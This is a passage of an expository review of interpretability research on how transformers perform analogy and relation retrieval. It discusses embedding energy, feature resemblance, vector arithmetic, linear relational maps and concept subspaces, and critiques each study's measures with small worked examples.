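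Because the labels are unique, a model could also pass the compositional test without combining two steps. In the query (A, r17, r40, ?), r40 occurs only on the step from B to C and its copy, so the answer must be C or C′, and the token A shows which category is right. The model can ignore r17. It will usually have seen other facts that end with r40 and have the same answer, such as one that starts from a fourth entity and reaches C through B. This would explain why compositional accuracy stayed so close to training accuracy and why removing atomic facts hardly affected it.

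Analogy has no such shortcut. If (C, f, C′) is the held-out fact, C′ never follows f during training. Every analogical fact the model sees lowers the score of C′ after f, because training raises the score of the right answer and lowers the scores of all the others. To answer correctly, the model has to get enough information from C to overcome this lowered score.

However, the default setup has few test cases. With ten entities per category there are ten analogical facts, and a tenth of them are held out. If the split works as the paper describes, each run tests one pair, so three random seeds give three test cases. Larger versions provide more. In one experiment, Minegishi and colleagues divided 100 entities into two, four or five categories, with a separate functor token for each category after the first. The version with two categories would have about five held-out pairs. Analogical reasoning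 emerged in all three versions, and fastest in the one with five categories, which had the smallest categories.

The word "functor" comes from category theory, where it has a stricter meaning. A category consists of objects and arrows, and an arrow from A to B followed by one from B to C always has a composite from A to C. In family relations, for example, "mother of" followed by "father of" gives "grandmother of". A functor maps one category to another and preserves these composites. In the transformer's task, the label from A to C is chosen at random, independently of the labels from A to B and from B to C, so there is no rule of composition to preserve. The functor here is only a matching of entities that keeps the labels the same. The task also lacks the higher-order relations that Gentner's theory uses to choose among possible correspondences. Every relation counts equally, and there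 is only one intended match.

### Three signals inside the model

Minegishi and colleagues tracked three quantities during training and compared them with the probability that the model gave to the right counterpart.

The first was the Dirichlet energy of the entity embeddings. Let $h_i$ be the embedding of entity $i$, and let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if $i$ and $j$ are counterparts and 0 otherwise. The energy is

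$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2.$$

Energy is low when counterparts lie close together. It fell substantially before the model began to solve analogies. Principal component plots showed the same change, with no visible order before training and two clearly aligned categories after 1,000 steps.

The second signal was the attention weight from the functor token, where the model makes its prediction, to the source entity. This weight also tended to rise before the model's performance on analogies improved.

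The third was a form of parallelism that compares a pair's offset with the functor token's own embedding instead of with another pair's offset:

$$\cos(h'_t - h_s,\; h_f).$$

The vectors $h_s$ and $h_f$ are the embeddings of the source and f, and $h'_t$ is the target's row in the unembedding matrix. This measure rose at the same time as the model's performance, for both trained and held-out pairs.

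Minegishi and colleagues put the three signals together as follows. Training first arranges the embeddings so that counterparts correspond. Attention then copies the source entity to the position of f, and the residual connection adds it to the vector already there. The sum lies close to the target:

$$e_t \approx e_s + f.$$

If this is right, the transformer itself carries out the vector addition that, with word2vec, was left to the researcher's program.

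### What the signals can distinguish

The energy measure comes from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, who used it to study how a language model represents a graph described in its prompt. Energy has a trivial minimum of zero when every item has the same vector, so they repeated their analysis after standardising the vectors, which rules this solution out. The results were similar but noisier.

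For analogies there is a more specific difficulty. Let $d_i$ be the offset from the $i$-th entity to its counterpart, for $n$ pairs, and let $m$ be the average of these offsets. The sum above counts each pair twice, once in each order, so

$$E = 2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert d_i\rVert^2 = 2n\Big(\lVert m\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert d_i - m\rVert^2\Big).$$

The first term in the brackets is the squared length of the average offset, and the second is the variance of the offsets around it. For one vector to map every entity to its counterpart, the variance has to be small, but the average offset can be any length. Energy falls when either term falls, so we can't tell from a drop in energy which term changed.

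Two small examples make the problem clear. Put two entities at $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$.

- If their counterparts are at $(0,3)$ and $(1,3)$, both offsets are $(0,3)$. Adding one vector solves every analogy, and the energy is 36.
- If their counterparts are at $(1,0)$ and $(0,0)$, the offsets are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. No single vector works for both pairs, and the energy is 4.

The arrangement that supports the additive account has nine times the energy of the one that rules it out. Reporting the variance as a share of the total in the brackets would be more informative. This share is 0 in the first example and 1 in the second. Doubling the length of every vector would quadruple the energy but leave the share unchanged.

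The plots of aligned categories suggest that the trained model is more like the first example, but they show only two dimensions. The third signal is more direct because it compares offsets with f. But in training, the token after f always belongs to the second category, so the model could learn to give all entities in that category a higher score after f, whatever the source. The vector for f would then point towards the whole category, and parallelism would rise for wrong counterparts as well as right ones. For example, if the source is at $(0,0)$ and f is $(0,3)$, the parallelism is 1 for the right answer at $(0,3)$ and still 0.95 for a wrong answer at $(1,3)$. Fournier and colleagues found the same problem with countries and mismatched capitals, and the remedy is again to compare the right pairs with wrong ones.

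The equation $e_t \approx e_s + f$ also leaves out part of the model. The attention head's matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ could rotate the source's embedding or remove most of it, and a feed-forward block with 512 hidden units then acts on the result. The raw embeddings may therefore satisfy the equation even if the model computes the answer through these other operations.

Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that several of their claims about mechanism rest mainly on correlations. They say stronger tests would be activation patching and direct edits to the geometry, such as changing the vector for f and checking whether the answer moves where the equation predicts.

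### When the ability disappears

With 1,000 relation labels, the model learned to solve analogies and then gradually lost the ability. The energy of its embeddings fell and then rose. Weight decay was zero in these runs, so it can't be the cause. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that fitting the training facts more closely disrupted the alignment that analogy depends on. They compare this with earlier findings that language models can learn to pick up a task from examples in the prompt (in-context learning) and later lose that ability as a competing circuit takes over.

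The energy and the ability both reversed direction, which is more persuasive evidence of a link than a single fall in energy would be. Many things change in one direction during training, so two that do may have little to do with each other.

Even so, part of a rise in energy might come from longer embedding vectors rather than lost alignment. Minegishi and colleagues note that embeddings can keep growing longer after accuracy has stopped improving, which can raise the energy slightly while performance stays the same. The variance share would also help separate these two causes, because it does not depend on vector length.

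### The same measures in language models

Minegishi and colleagues next looked for the same pattern in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of open language models from Google. They put a small version of the task in the prompt and did no further training. The prompt links entity 1 to entity 2 by relation a and to entity 3 by relation b. It then links entity 6 to entity 4 by a and to entity 7 by b. Finally, the researchers told the model that 1 corresponds to 6 and asked what 3 corresponds to. The answer is 7, and the smaller model gave it a probability of 0.74.

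The numbering is deliberately irregular, because if the second category had been 4, 5 and 6, the model could have answered by adding 3 to each number. The model's answer also depended on the prompt's format. When the prompt used labels such as "r12" and an explicit "f", as in the original task, the model gave 6 a higher probability than 7, and without the brackets that mark entities it gave 7 a probability of only 0.09.

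Energy fell over the course of training in the small transformer, whereas in Gemma it fell from layer to layer within a single forward pass. The decrease began in the later layers, at about the same point as the probability of the right answer, measured with the logit lens, rose. This probability peaked at a later layer when the prompt contained more entities. Llama models showed similar trends. A linear probe could usually detect the answer somewhat earlier than the logit lens, so the information is probably available before the logit lens can detect it.

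These results are hard to interpret because every entity in the prompt occupies the same place in its category's description as its counterpart does. Entities 3 and 7 both follow the letter b and come last, while 2 and 4 both follow the letter a. Counterparts would move closer together and energy would fall even if the hidden states came to encode only what an entity follows or where it stands in the pattern. In this prompt, following the same letter is the relational role, so the model may not need anything more abstract. Listing the second category's facts in a different order would at least separate the role from the position. In the longer prompts, the answer is also the only entity of the second category that does not yet have a partner, so the model could find it by elimination.

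The last test used E-KAR, a set of multiple-choice analogy questions in ordinary language. The model has to choose the word pair with the same relation as a given pair. On 868 questions, the energy between the given pair and the correct choice fell through the layers of the larger Gemma model, and the probability of the correct choice then rose. The reported result covers only the correct choice. If the energy also fell for the wrong choices, the fall would not explain why the model chose correctly.

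A dispute over Park and colleagues' work shows why the timing of such changes is weak evidence. They arranged unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" on a grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences of words produced by random walks between neighbours. As a sequence grew, the model's vectors for the words took on the shape of the grid. Energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at naming valid next words, which suggested that the model first built a map of the grid and then used it.

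*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation. An induction circuit is a set of attention heads that predicts B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. Neighbouring words in a random walk are always neighbours on the grid, so this copying rule produces valid answers without an internal map of the grid. Ablating the heads in these circuits substantially reduced the model's performance. The grid was still visible in the vectors, but its appearance just before the improvement does not show that it caused the improvement. The Gemma results rely on the same kind of timing evidence and have no comparable ablation to support them.

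### Transferring a property to a similar entity

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, simplified the transformer until they could prove what training does to its vectors. They also defined analogy differently, as reasoning that if two entities share some properties, a further property of one probably belongs to the other too.

One of their examples uses furniture. The training data contains three facts:

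- A chair is used for resting.
- A sofa is used for resting.
- A sofa is classified as furniture.

The first two are similarity premises, and the third is an attribution premise. The model passes the test if it concludes that a chair is furniture. Xu and colleagues measure only whether the property transfers, so a conclusion can count as a success even if it is false.

The task has $N$ pairs of entities, $a_i$ and $a'_i$. In training, the model learns that both have the property $b_i$ under relation $r_1$ and that $a'_i$ has the property $c_i$ under relation $r_2$. At test time, it must give the property of $a_i$ under $r_2$, and the expected answer is $c_i$. All the input vectors are perpendicular to one another, so the model starts with no indication that $a_i$ and $a'_i$ are alike.

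The simplified model has one attention operation that mixes the entity with the relation, a value matrix $V$ that transforms the mixture, and a linear layer that turns the result into a score for each possible answer. The first stage of training updates the attention and the value matrix, and the second updates only the linear layer.

### Why a shared property aligns two vectors

Each possible answer $k$ has its own vector of weights $w_k$ in the final layer, which starts out random. The more closely the output of $V$ points along $w_k$, the higher the score for $k$. So when the right answer to a training example is $b_i$, gradient descent changes $V$ to move the example's output towards $w_{b_i}$.

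A chair and a sofa have the same correct answer for the relation "used for", so training pushes both transformed vectors, $Va_i$ and $Va'_i$, in the same direction. The weights start as very small random values, so this shared push soon outweighs the initial differences between the two vectors, and they end up nearly parallel. Xu and colleagues call this feature resemblance.

In the second stage, the final layer learns to answer "furniture" when the sofa's vector is combined with "is classified as". This answer transfers to the chair because the chair's vector is nearly the same, so combining it with "is classified as" produces nearly the same scores.

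The attribution premise complicates this a little. If the model learns all three kinds of fact together, the sofa's vector also moves towards "furniture" during the first stage, while the chair's does not. Xu and colleagues therefore let the similarity premises appear $\kappa$ times as often as the attribution premises. A rough calculation shows the effect. Ignore the initial noise, and suppose that $w_b$ and $w_c$ are perpendicular and equally long. The chair's vector is then proportional to $\kappa w_b$ and the sofa's to $\kappa w_b + w_c$, which gives a cosine similarity of

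$$\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{\kappa^2 + 1}}.$$

For $\kappa$ = 1, 3 and 5, this is 0.71, 0.95 and 0.98. In Xu and colleagues' one-layer experiments, the measured values were 0.67, 0.92 and 0.94.

They prove that the cosine similarity between $Va_i$ and $Va'_i$ after the first stage is $1 - o(1)$, so it approaches 1 as the model's vectors grow longer (Proposition 1). They also prove that at some point in the second stage, the model both fits its training data closely and answers every analogical question correctly (Theorem 1). Both results hold with high probability and require long enough vectors, small initial weights, a small learning rate and a large enough $\kappa$. The large $\kappa$ seems to be needed more for the proof than for the model, because the trained models answered every question correctly even when $\kappa$ was 1.

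### Why the order of training matters

The same reasoning predicts when transfer should fail. Suppose the model first learns only that a chair is used for resting and a sofa is furniture. Training pushes the chair's vector towards "resting" and the sofa's towards "furniture", and these directions are nearly perpendicular. If the model later learns that a sofa is used for resting, it can fit this fact by changing the final layer. Nothing brings the sofa's vector closer to the chair's, so what the model has learned about sofas does not carry over to chairs.

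Xu and colleagues proved that with this order, the simplified model fits all the premises but answers analogical questions at chance, with an error rate of $1 - 1/N$. If it learns both similarity premises before the attribution premise, it answers all the analogical questions correctly.

The proof assumes that the value matrix stays fixed in the later phase, so the two vectors cannot align. The failure also occurs without this assumption. When Xu and colleagues trained every part of a one-layer model throughout, learning the similarity last gave a success rate of 0.67%. The two vectors moved closer together, to a cosine similarity of 0.44, but not close enough for the property to transfer.

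They then tested the prediction on larger models. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2, an older language model architecture, on the same synthetic facts, and fine-tuned three pretrained models on sentences like those about chairs and sofas. The table gives the success rate for each order of training, with the cosine similarity between the paired entities in brackets.

| Model | All premises together | Attribution last | Similarity last |
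|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, synthetic facts | 100% (0.92) | 100% (0.97) | 0% (0.00) |
| GPT-2, synthetic facts | 100% (1.00) | 100% (0.80) | 0.7% (0.43) |
| Llama-3-1B | 73% (0.82) | 86% (0.80) | 53% (0.64) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% (0.85) | 72% (0.80) | 33% (0.75) |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84% (0.38) | 75% (0.38) | 34% (0.27) |

Learning the similarity last gave the worst result in every model, as the theory predicts. In the pretrained models, the difference is less clear and has more possible explanations. These models had probably learned during pretraining that chairs are furniture, which may be why they often succeeded even when they learned the similarity last. With this order, the last phase of fine-tuning may also have weakened what the models had learned about the categories in the first phase.

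The cosine similarities for the pretrained models are also less informative than they look. Llama did better with attribution last than with all premises together, although its vectors were slightly less similar. Xu and colleagues explain that the vectors of trained language models tend to lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated entities can have a high cosine similarity. In Qwen-3-8B, the similarities of the full hidden states did not separate the conditions well. The values in the table come from a narrower measure that keeps only the strongest 20% of feed-forward activations at the tokens that express the relation. This measure gives the expected ordering, but one can't tell from this model alone whether a measure chosen in advance would have done so.

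Xu and colleagues also proved that, in a stack of purely linear layers trained one at a time, the vectors for inputs with the same answer become more alike, or at least hardly less alike, from each layer to the next. GPT-2 showed the same trend. This fits the fall in energy through Gemma's layers, but it also offers a more ordinary explanation for that fall, since vectors may converge simply because they lead to the same output.

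### Two-step reasoning as a special case

Xu and colleagues extend the result to two-step reasoning, in which a model learns that $a$ leads to $b$ and that $b$ leads to $c$, and must infer that $a$ leads to $c$. This becomes an analogy in their sense if $b$ takes the place of the similar entity $a'$. The premises are then that $a$ leads to $b$, $b$ leads to $b$, and $b$ leads to $c$.

The model needs the middle premise, "b leads to b", even though it seems to add no information. The model represents $b$ as an input vector and, separately, as an answer direction in the final layer, and nothing connects the two at the start. Training on the middle premise, which Xu and colleagues call an identity bridge, pushes the input vector for $b$ towards the answer direction for $b$. The input vector for $a$ already points in that direction, so the two input vectors align and $c$ transfers from $b$ to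 $a$. GPT-2 answered 99.7% of the two-step questions with these bridges and none without them. Without the bridges, the cosine similarity between $a$ and $b$ was 0.02.

The test question mentions only the second relation, so answering it is not quite two-step reasoning in the usual sense. Suppose the model learns that Alice's manager is Carol and that Carol's home town is Leeds. The model is then given "Alice" and "home town", and the correct answer is "Leeds". A normal two-step question would ask for the home town of Alice's manager. The compositional questions in Minegishi and colleagues' task do include both relations, although the model can ignore the first because the labels are unique. The theorem therefore shows how a property can transfer from one entity to an associated one, which is different from following two relations in order.

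### Two definitions of analogy

The two studies use the word "analogy" for different tasks. Xu and colleagues give the model two entities that share a property, and it has to transfer a further property from one to the other. A chair and a sofa lead to the same answer, "resting", and that shared answer aligns their vectors. In Gentner's terms, this is closer to ordinary similarity than to analogy, because being used for resting is an attribute of each object. Xu and colleagues say that their definition also covers four-term analogies if each pair of terms is treated as a single object, but their experiments do not test this.

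In the task of Minegishi and colleagues, the two entities, A and A′, share no answers. The label r17 leads from A to B and from A′ to B′, and B and B′ are different tokens. A and A′ share only their place in a pattern of relations, as the sun and the nucleus do, and the model has to find the counterpart instead of being given it. This is closer to structure-mapping, but the proof in *Feature Resemblance* relies on a shared answer, so it does not explain why the embeddings of the two categories align here.

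The proposed mechanisms also predict different geometry. If a property transfers because two entities have nearly the same vector, the offset between them and the energy should both shrink towards zero. If the model instead reaches a counterpart by adding a vector, the two categories can remain any distance apart as long as every pair has the same offset $m$, and the energy stays at $2n\lVert m\rVert^2$.

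## How do language models apply a relation to a new entity?

Minegishi and colleagues proposed that their small transformer finds a counterpart by adding one vector to the source entity. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) had reported a similar step in pretrained language models three years earlier, in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. Their evidence is stronger than the energy curves from Gemma because they also changed the models' internal states and measured the effect on the answers.

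Most studies of this question name the relation in the prompt, for example by asking for the capital of Poland, so the model only has to apply it. Lee and colleagues studied the harder case of analogies, where the model also has to work out the relation from the first pair.

### From "Poland" to "Warsaw" in one step

Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model, a question about the capital of France with its answer, followed by the same question about Poland. They then applied the logit lens to the last position after every layer and saw three stages:

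- **Argument formation.** After many layers with no clear pattern, "Poland" becomes the top-ranked token and stays there until layer 18.
- **Function application.** The feed-forward block at layer 19 adds its output to the residual stream, and "Warsaw" replaces "Poland" at the top.
- **Saturation.** "Warsaw" stays at the top through the remaining layers.

The same pattern appeared, on average, when models had to capitalise a word or put a verb into the past tense. It also appeared in most of the other models tested, which ranged from 124 million to 176 billion parameters.

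To test whether the feed-forward output carries the relation, Merullo and colleagues saved the layer-19 feed-forward output from the Poland run. They then replaced the outputs of the last six feed-forward blocks with this vector while the model processed an unrelated prompt that repeated the words "table mug free China". The prompt normally leads the model to predict "China" and contains nothing about capitals. With the replacement, "Beijing" became the top prediction.

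Across all countries, the right capital moved from roughly 10th place to 3rd, and it came first in 21.3% of cases. The equivalent vectors put the right answer first in 53.5% of cases for capitalising and 7.8% for the past tense. The result is causal because a vector from one country's run changed the output for other countries in the right direction. It is also incomplete, because the vector had no real effect for about 37% of the countries.

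The same vector can lead to a different capital for each country because it only favors capitals over countries, and the state for each country already links it to its own capital. Suppose that the state for "China" gives "China" a score of 9, "Beijing" 6 and "Warsaw" 2. The vector lowers the score of every country by 4 and raises the score of every capital by 3. The scores are now 5, 9 and 5, so "Beijing" has the highest. If the state for "Poland" gives "Warsaw" 6 and "Beijing" 2, the same vector makes "Warsaw" the highest. A word2vec offset works in the same way. In the five-word example, the offset from France to Paris was $(0, 0, 1)$, which carries no information about France.

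The errors fit this reading. When the vector failed, the top word was usually still the country, but sometimes it was the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. We would expect this if the vector promotes cities in general and the model only weakly associates Armenia with Yerevan.

Merullo and colleagues also deleted feed-forward blocks, starting from the last layer. Removing 24 blocks from BLOOM, the largest model, cut accuracy by 73%, to 1%, when the model had to capitalise a colour word from the prompt, but by only 17% when it could copy the word unchanged. So these blocks matter much more when the answer is missing from the prompt, as "Tokyo" is in the running example.

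However, the additive step has a limited range. In six further tasks, Merullo and colleagues found no sign of argument formation for relations in which several inputs share an answer, such as a country's official language. Even noun plurals, which are one-to-one, mostly did not show the pattern. In GPT-J, a larger model, the saved vectors worked well for capitalising words but only weakly for naming capital cities. Merullo and colleagues also note that other researchers had found a different mechanism, in which early layers add facts to the subject's state and attention heads later extract the one relevant to the prompt.

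### A relation as a linear map

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) examines how a model gets from the hidden state of a subject to its prediction. In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let $s$ be the hidden state at the end of "Miles Davis" after some early or middle layer, and let $o$ be the final state from which the model predicts "trumpet". Everything in between, including many attention heads and feed-forward blocks, computes a complicated function $F$ with $o = F(s)$. The paper tests whether a much simpler function can approximate $F$.

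They used the Jacobian, which is the table of all the rates at which the numbers in $o$ change as the numbers in $s$ change. Near one subject $s_0$, with Jacobian $W$, any smooth function is approximately

$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + W(s - s_0) = Ws + b, \qquad b = F(s_0) - Ws_0.$$

This approximation follows from ordinary calculus and holds only close to $s_0$. The stronger hypothesis is that one $W$ and one $b$ work for every subject of a relation. To test this, Hernandez and colleagues averaged $W$ and $b$ over eight examples, such as eight musicians and their instruments, and applied the result to other musicians.

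They also had to multiply $W$ by a constant $\beta$, because the averaged Jacobian underestimates how much the output changes from one subject to another:

$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b.$$

The linear relational embedding (LRE) worked best for GPT-J with $\beta = 2.25$. With $\beta = 0$, the formula ignores the subject and always gives the same answer, which matched GPT-J's 17% of the time on average. Agreement rose to 43% with $\beta = 1$ and 59% with $\beta = 2.25$.

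Hernandez and colleagues call this agreement faithfulness. They measured whether the map's top token matched the model's, using only facts that the model got right. For 48% of the 47 relations, a map recovered the right answer for most subjects. The table gives some of the results for GPT-J, along with the success rate of a causal edit described below.

| Relation | Possible answers | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
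|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Adjective to antonym | 95 | 69% | 86% |
| City to country | 21 | 44% | 89% |
| Person to father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company to CEO | 287 | 6% | 31% |

GPT-J could name the CEOs of dozens of companies, so the low score in the last row is not due to a lack of knowledge. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves such facts in some nonlinear way.

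### Why a matrix can do more than an offset

An offset is the special case in which $W$ leaves every vector unchanged and the map only adds $b$. A general matrix can also stretch, rotate and reflect vectors, which lets it handle opposites and the days of the week, as explained earlier. It can also map different vectors to the same point, which makes many-to-one relations possible.

Put Chicago at $(5, 1)$ and Springfield at $(5, 4)$, where the first number depends on the state and the second on the city. No single offset takes both cities to Illinois, because they would still be three units apart after the move. But the matrix

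$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

deletes the second number and sends both cities to $(5, 0)$. Adding $b$ then moves that point to wherever Illinois is.

A matrix also helps because $s$ and $o$ come from different layers and different positions. The subject's state contains much that is irrelevant to the question, and an offset would carry all of it into the output. Hernandez and colleagues found that a pure offset, estimated as the average of $o - s$, was much less faithful than the full map. A map applied to the subject's embedding, before any layer had acted on it, was also much less faithful. The early layers therefore seem to add information about the subject that the map depends on.

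GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 numbers each, so a matrix could in principle link hundreds of subjects to arbitrary answers without capturing anything general, which is why the test on new subjects matters. An ordinary linear regression fitted to eight examples did worse on this test than the Jacobian, which uses the model's own computation around those examples.

### Changing the answer by inverting the map

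A map can predict an answer without describing anything the model uses, so Hernandez and colleagues also ran it backwards. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they first obtained the output state $o'$ for Cat Stevens, who does. They then calculated how the state for Miles Davis would have to change to produce it:

$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o).$$

Here $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$. An exact inverse would work badly because if $W$ shrinks a direction a thousandfold, the inverse stretches it a thousandfold, along with any noise. Hernandez and colleagues therefore kept only the directions that $W$ transmits most strongly. They added $\Delta s$ to the state at "Miles Davis" and let the model continue. They counted the edit as a success if "guitar" became the top prediction.

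The edits succeeded 81% of the time in GPT-J, averaged over the relations. This was close to the rate the researchers got by replacing the state for Miles Davis with the one for Cat Stevens, which is the best such an edit could be expected to do. They chose the layer and the number of directions separately for each relation to maximize success, so these rates are somewhat optimistic.

The edits show that certain directions in the subject's state control the answer, but not that the model multiplies anything by $W$. The matrix summarises the effect of many layers, and very different arrangements of heads and feed-forward blocks could produce the same matrix. An edit can also succeed where the map predicts the model's answers poorly. For cities and their countries, the map agreed with the model only 44% of the time, but 89% of the edits worked, so it is apparently easier to push a state firmly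 towards another city than to predict what the model does with it.

### Is the relation in the matrix?

Later studies suggest that the matrix contains less information about the particular relation than its size implies. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Three of the maps predict a gender, one from a personal characteristic, one from a university degree and one from an occupation. These were largely interchangeable, with a faithfulness of around 65% in any combination. Maps for relations with nothing in common scored zero on each other's subjects. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as a gender or a country, from whatever subject they are applied to.

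A broad property like "city in this country" would not distinguish a country's capital from its largest city. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) tested where that distinction comes from, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. They split each relation's map into the part that depends on the subject, $\beta W s$, and the constant $b$, which they call the anchor, and then combined the anchor from one relation with the subject part from the other.

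The map for capitals produced 12 of the 22 capitals, both with its own subject part and with the subject part from the map for largest cities. The map for largest cities dropped from 12 correct answers to 8 when it used the subject part from the map for capitals. Neither map's anchor produced any correct city on its own. In these cases, then, most of the difference between the two relations lies in the anchor, which is a constant vector, and the matrix supplies information about the country that both relations can use.

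That makes the linear map more like the additive update of Merullo and colleagues, in which a constant vector also selects the kind of answer and the state supplies the entity. But the numbers are small, and the two relations are very similar. Rohweder and colleagues found a similar result for an athlete's sport and playing position, which are also closely related. The results of Christ and colleagues make it unlikely that one matrix would work for all relations.

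If the subject's state supplies most of the answer, a relation should be easier to approximate when the model already associates the subject with the answer. Rohweder and colleagues tested this with the neutral prompt "{} is known for", inserting a country, person or other subject. They used Jacobians from this prompt to read out what the model associates with each subject, then checked how highly the answer to a specific question ranked. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74, although the readout contained no information about the relation. The correlation was positive in all six other models they tested, but mostly weaker.

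This helps to explain why results are so good for capitals and so poor for fathers. A country's name readily brings its capital to mind, but few people are known for who their father is. It also suggests that "applying a relation" to a familiar entity mostly means selecting one of the facts the model has already loaded, rather than working out an answer from the relation, as a person might do with an unfamiliar family tree.

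Faithfulness also has weaknesses as a measure. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) points out that a map scores well when it and the model both keep repeating a default answer. For example, when Rohweder and colleagues ask OLMo-3-7B where 91 people studied, its answer counts as "University" for 54 of them, because the test counts only the first token. In four other models, linear maps still beat a constant guess by 33 to 37 percentage points, so default answers explain only part of the maps' success. Because faithfulness can reward default answers, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) relies mainly on the causal edit. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026), Valer, Gresele and colleagues replaced the Jacobian, which they consider crude, with a trained probe and found that how linear a relation looks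 depends on the model, the layer and the wording of the question.

### Parallelograms in the right subspace

A hidden state has to represent a word's spelling, grammar and position as well as its meaning. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) suspected that this extra information was hiding the parallelograms. To remove it, they used attention heads that an earlier study had identified.

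In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that copy whole words and not just single tokens. They placed a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing", after a string of random tokens, and then repeated the string. Next they patched each head's output from this prompt into one whose first half had been scrambled, and measured how much this raised the probability of the word's second token. A head that raises it is probably copying the whole word. Ablating the highest-scoring heads, which they call concept induction heads, made the model worse at translating words and producing synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Ablating the heads that copy single tokens made it worse at copying nonsense instead.

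The arithmetic study adds up the products of the matrices that determine what each head copies, $W_O$ and $W_V$, for the 80 highest-scoring concept heads $C$:

$$L = \sum_{h \in C} W_O^{h}\, W_V^{h}.$$

Multiplying a hidden state by $L$ keeps the information that these heads tend to copy and suppresses the rest. The researchers put each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and took its hidden state $x$ from Llama-2-7B. They checked whether $Lx_{\text{Athens}} - Lx_{\text{Greece}} + Lx_{\text{China}}$ was closest to $Lx_{\text{Beijing}}$. The nearest neighbour was correct 80% of the time with this transformation and 47% of the time with the raw hidden states.

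A small example shows how irrelevant information can spoil the arithmetic. Let the first two numbers represent meaning and the third represent spelling:

- Greece $(1, 0, 3)$
- Athens $(1, 1, -2)$
- China $(4, 0, 1)$
- Beijing $(4, 1, 5)$

Athens minus Greece plus China is $(4, 1, -4)$. The first two numbers match Beijing's exactly, but the third is so far off that the nearest word is Athens, at a distance of 3.6, while Beijing is 9 away. If we delete the third number, the result lands on Beijing, because the four words form a parallelogram in the first two dimensions but not in the third.

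Feucht and colleagues could reduce $L$ from Llama-2-7B's 4,096 dimensions to its 256 strongest directions without losing accuracy. Accuracy also depends on which heads are used. The sum over all attention heads did worse on capitals and on family words such as "uncle" and "aunt". The heads that copy single tokens did best on changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding". Pairs of words can therefore differ by a consistent offset in one subspace but not in another, which a single measure of parallelism over the whole hidden state would miss.

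The test is easier than the word2vec benchmark because the nearest neighbour had to come from the words in the task, not from the whole vocabulary. But it is also harder because the input words were apparently allowed as answers, since Feucht and colleagues report that many errors were input words.

The study does not show that Llama itself adds vectors in this subspace. The researchers did the subtraction and addition outside the model, as with word2vec, and did not put the result back in to see whether the output changed. The matrix $L$ also combines heads from different layers, so $Lx$ does not exist as a single vector anywhere in the network. Ablations in the earlier study show that the model uses these heads for translation and synonyms, which makes it plausible that the subspace matters for other tasks that depend on meaning. But the ablations did not test capitals, and copying a word's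 meaning is different from adding an offset to it. Other researchers do add sums of head outputs, called function vectors, back into the model, and their work bears on whether the parts that represent a relation also drive the answer.

### Finding the relation in the first pair

In the studies so far, the relation was either stated in the prompt or chosen by the researcher. Lee and colleagues used analogies such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the model has to infer the relation "author of" from the first pair. They combined pairs from a database into 50,000 analogies and removed two kinds of unsuitable case.

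One filter required the model to complete both "The author of Persuasion is" and "The author of 1984 is", so that a later failure could not be due to ignorance of the facts. Lee and colleagues also excluded cases where the model answered "George Orwell" to "1984 is to" alone, or to the analogy with "Jane Austen" deleted, because it did not need the full first pair. After filtering, Qwen2.5-14B had 2,600 analogies, of which it solved 1,478. Llama-2-13B and Gemma-7B each solved slightly under half of theirs. These are older models, and the filters remove many easy cases, so the rates are weak evidence of how well language models solve analogies in general.

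Even with the shortcut filter, the model may not be using the relation. It could instead infer from "Jane Austen" that the answer should be a person, and George Orwell may well be the most likely person to follow "1984". Ruling this out would require first pairs with the same kinds of entity but a different relation, such as a novel and its main character.

The knockout experiment that showed the final position depends on the second and third terms also showed that information from "Jane Austen" mattered in slightly earlier layers than information from "1984". In the analogies that the model got wrong, blocking the word "as" in the early and middle layers often changed the output. Because knockout is an intervention, these results are causal evidence that the output depends on information passing from "Jane Austen" to the end of the prompt, but they don't show that this information is the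 relation.

Lee and colleagues used Patchscopes to find out what the states contain. They gave the model a second prompt with worked examples such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of". The last line read "Persuasion is to x", and they replaced the state at "x" with the state from "Jane Austen" in the original run. If the model continued with "author of", they counted the relation as present in that state. They used a different prompt to check whether a state contained facts about the entity itself.

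Facts about the entities were present in the middle and upper layers whether or not the model solved the analogy. The relation was present much more often when the model succeeded. Lee and colleagues infer that failures reflect missing relational information.

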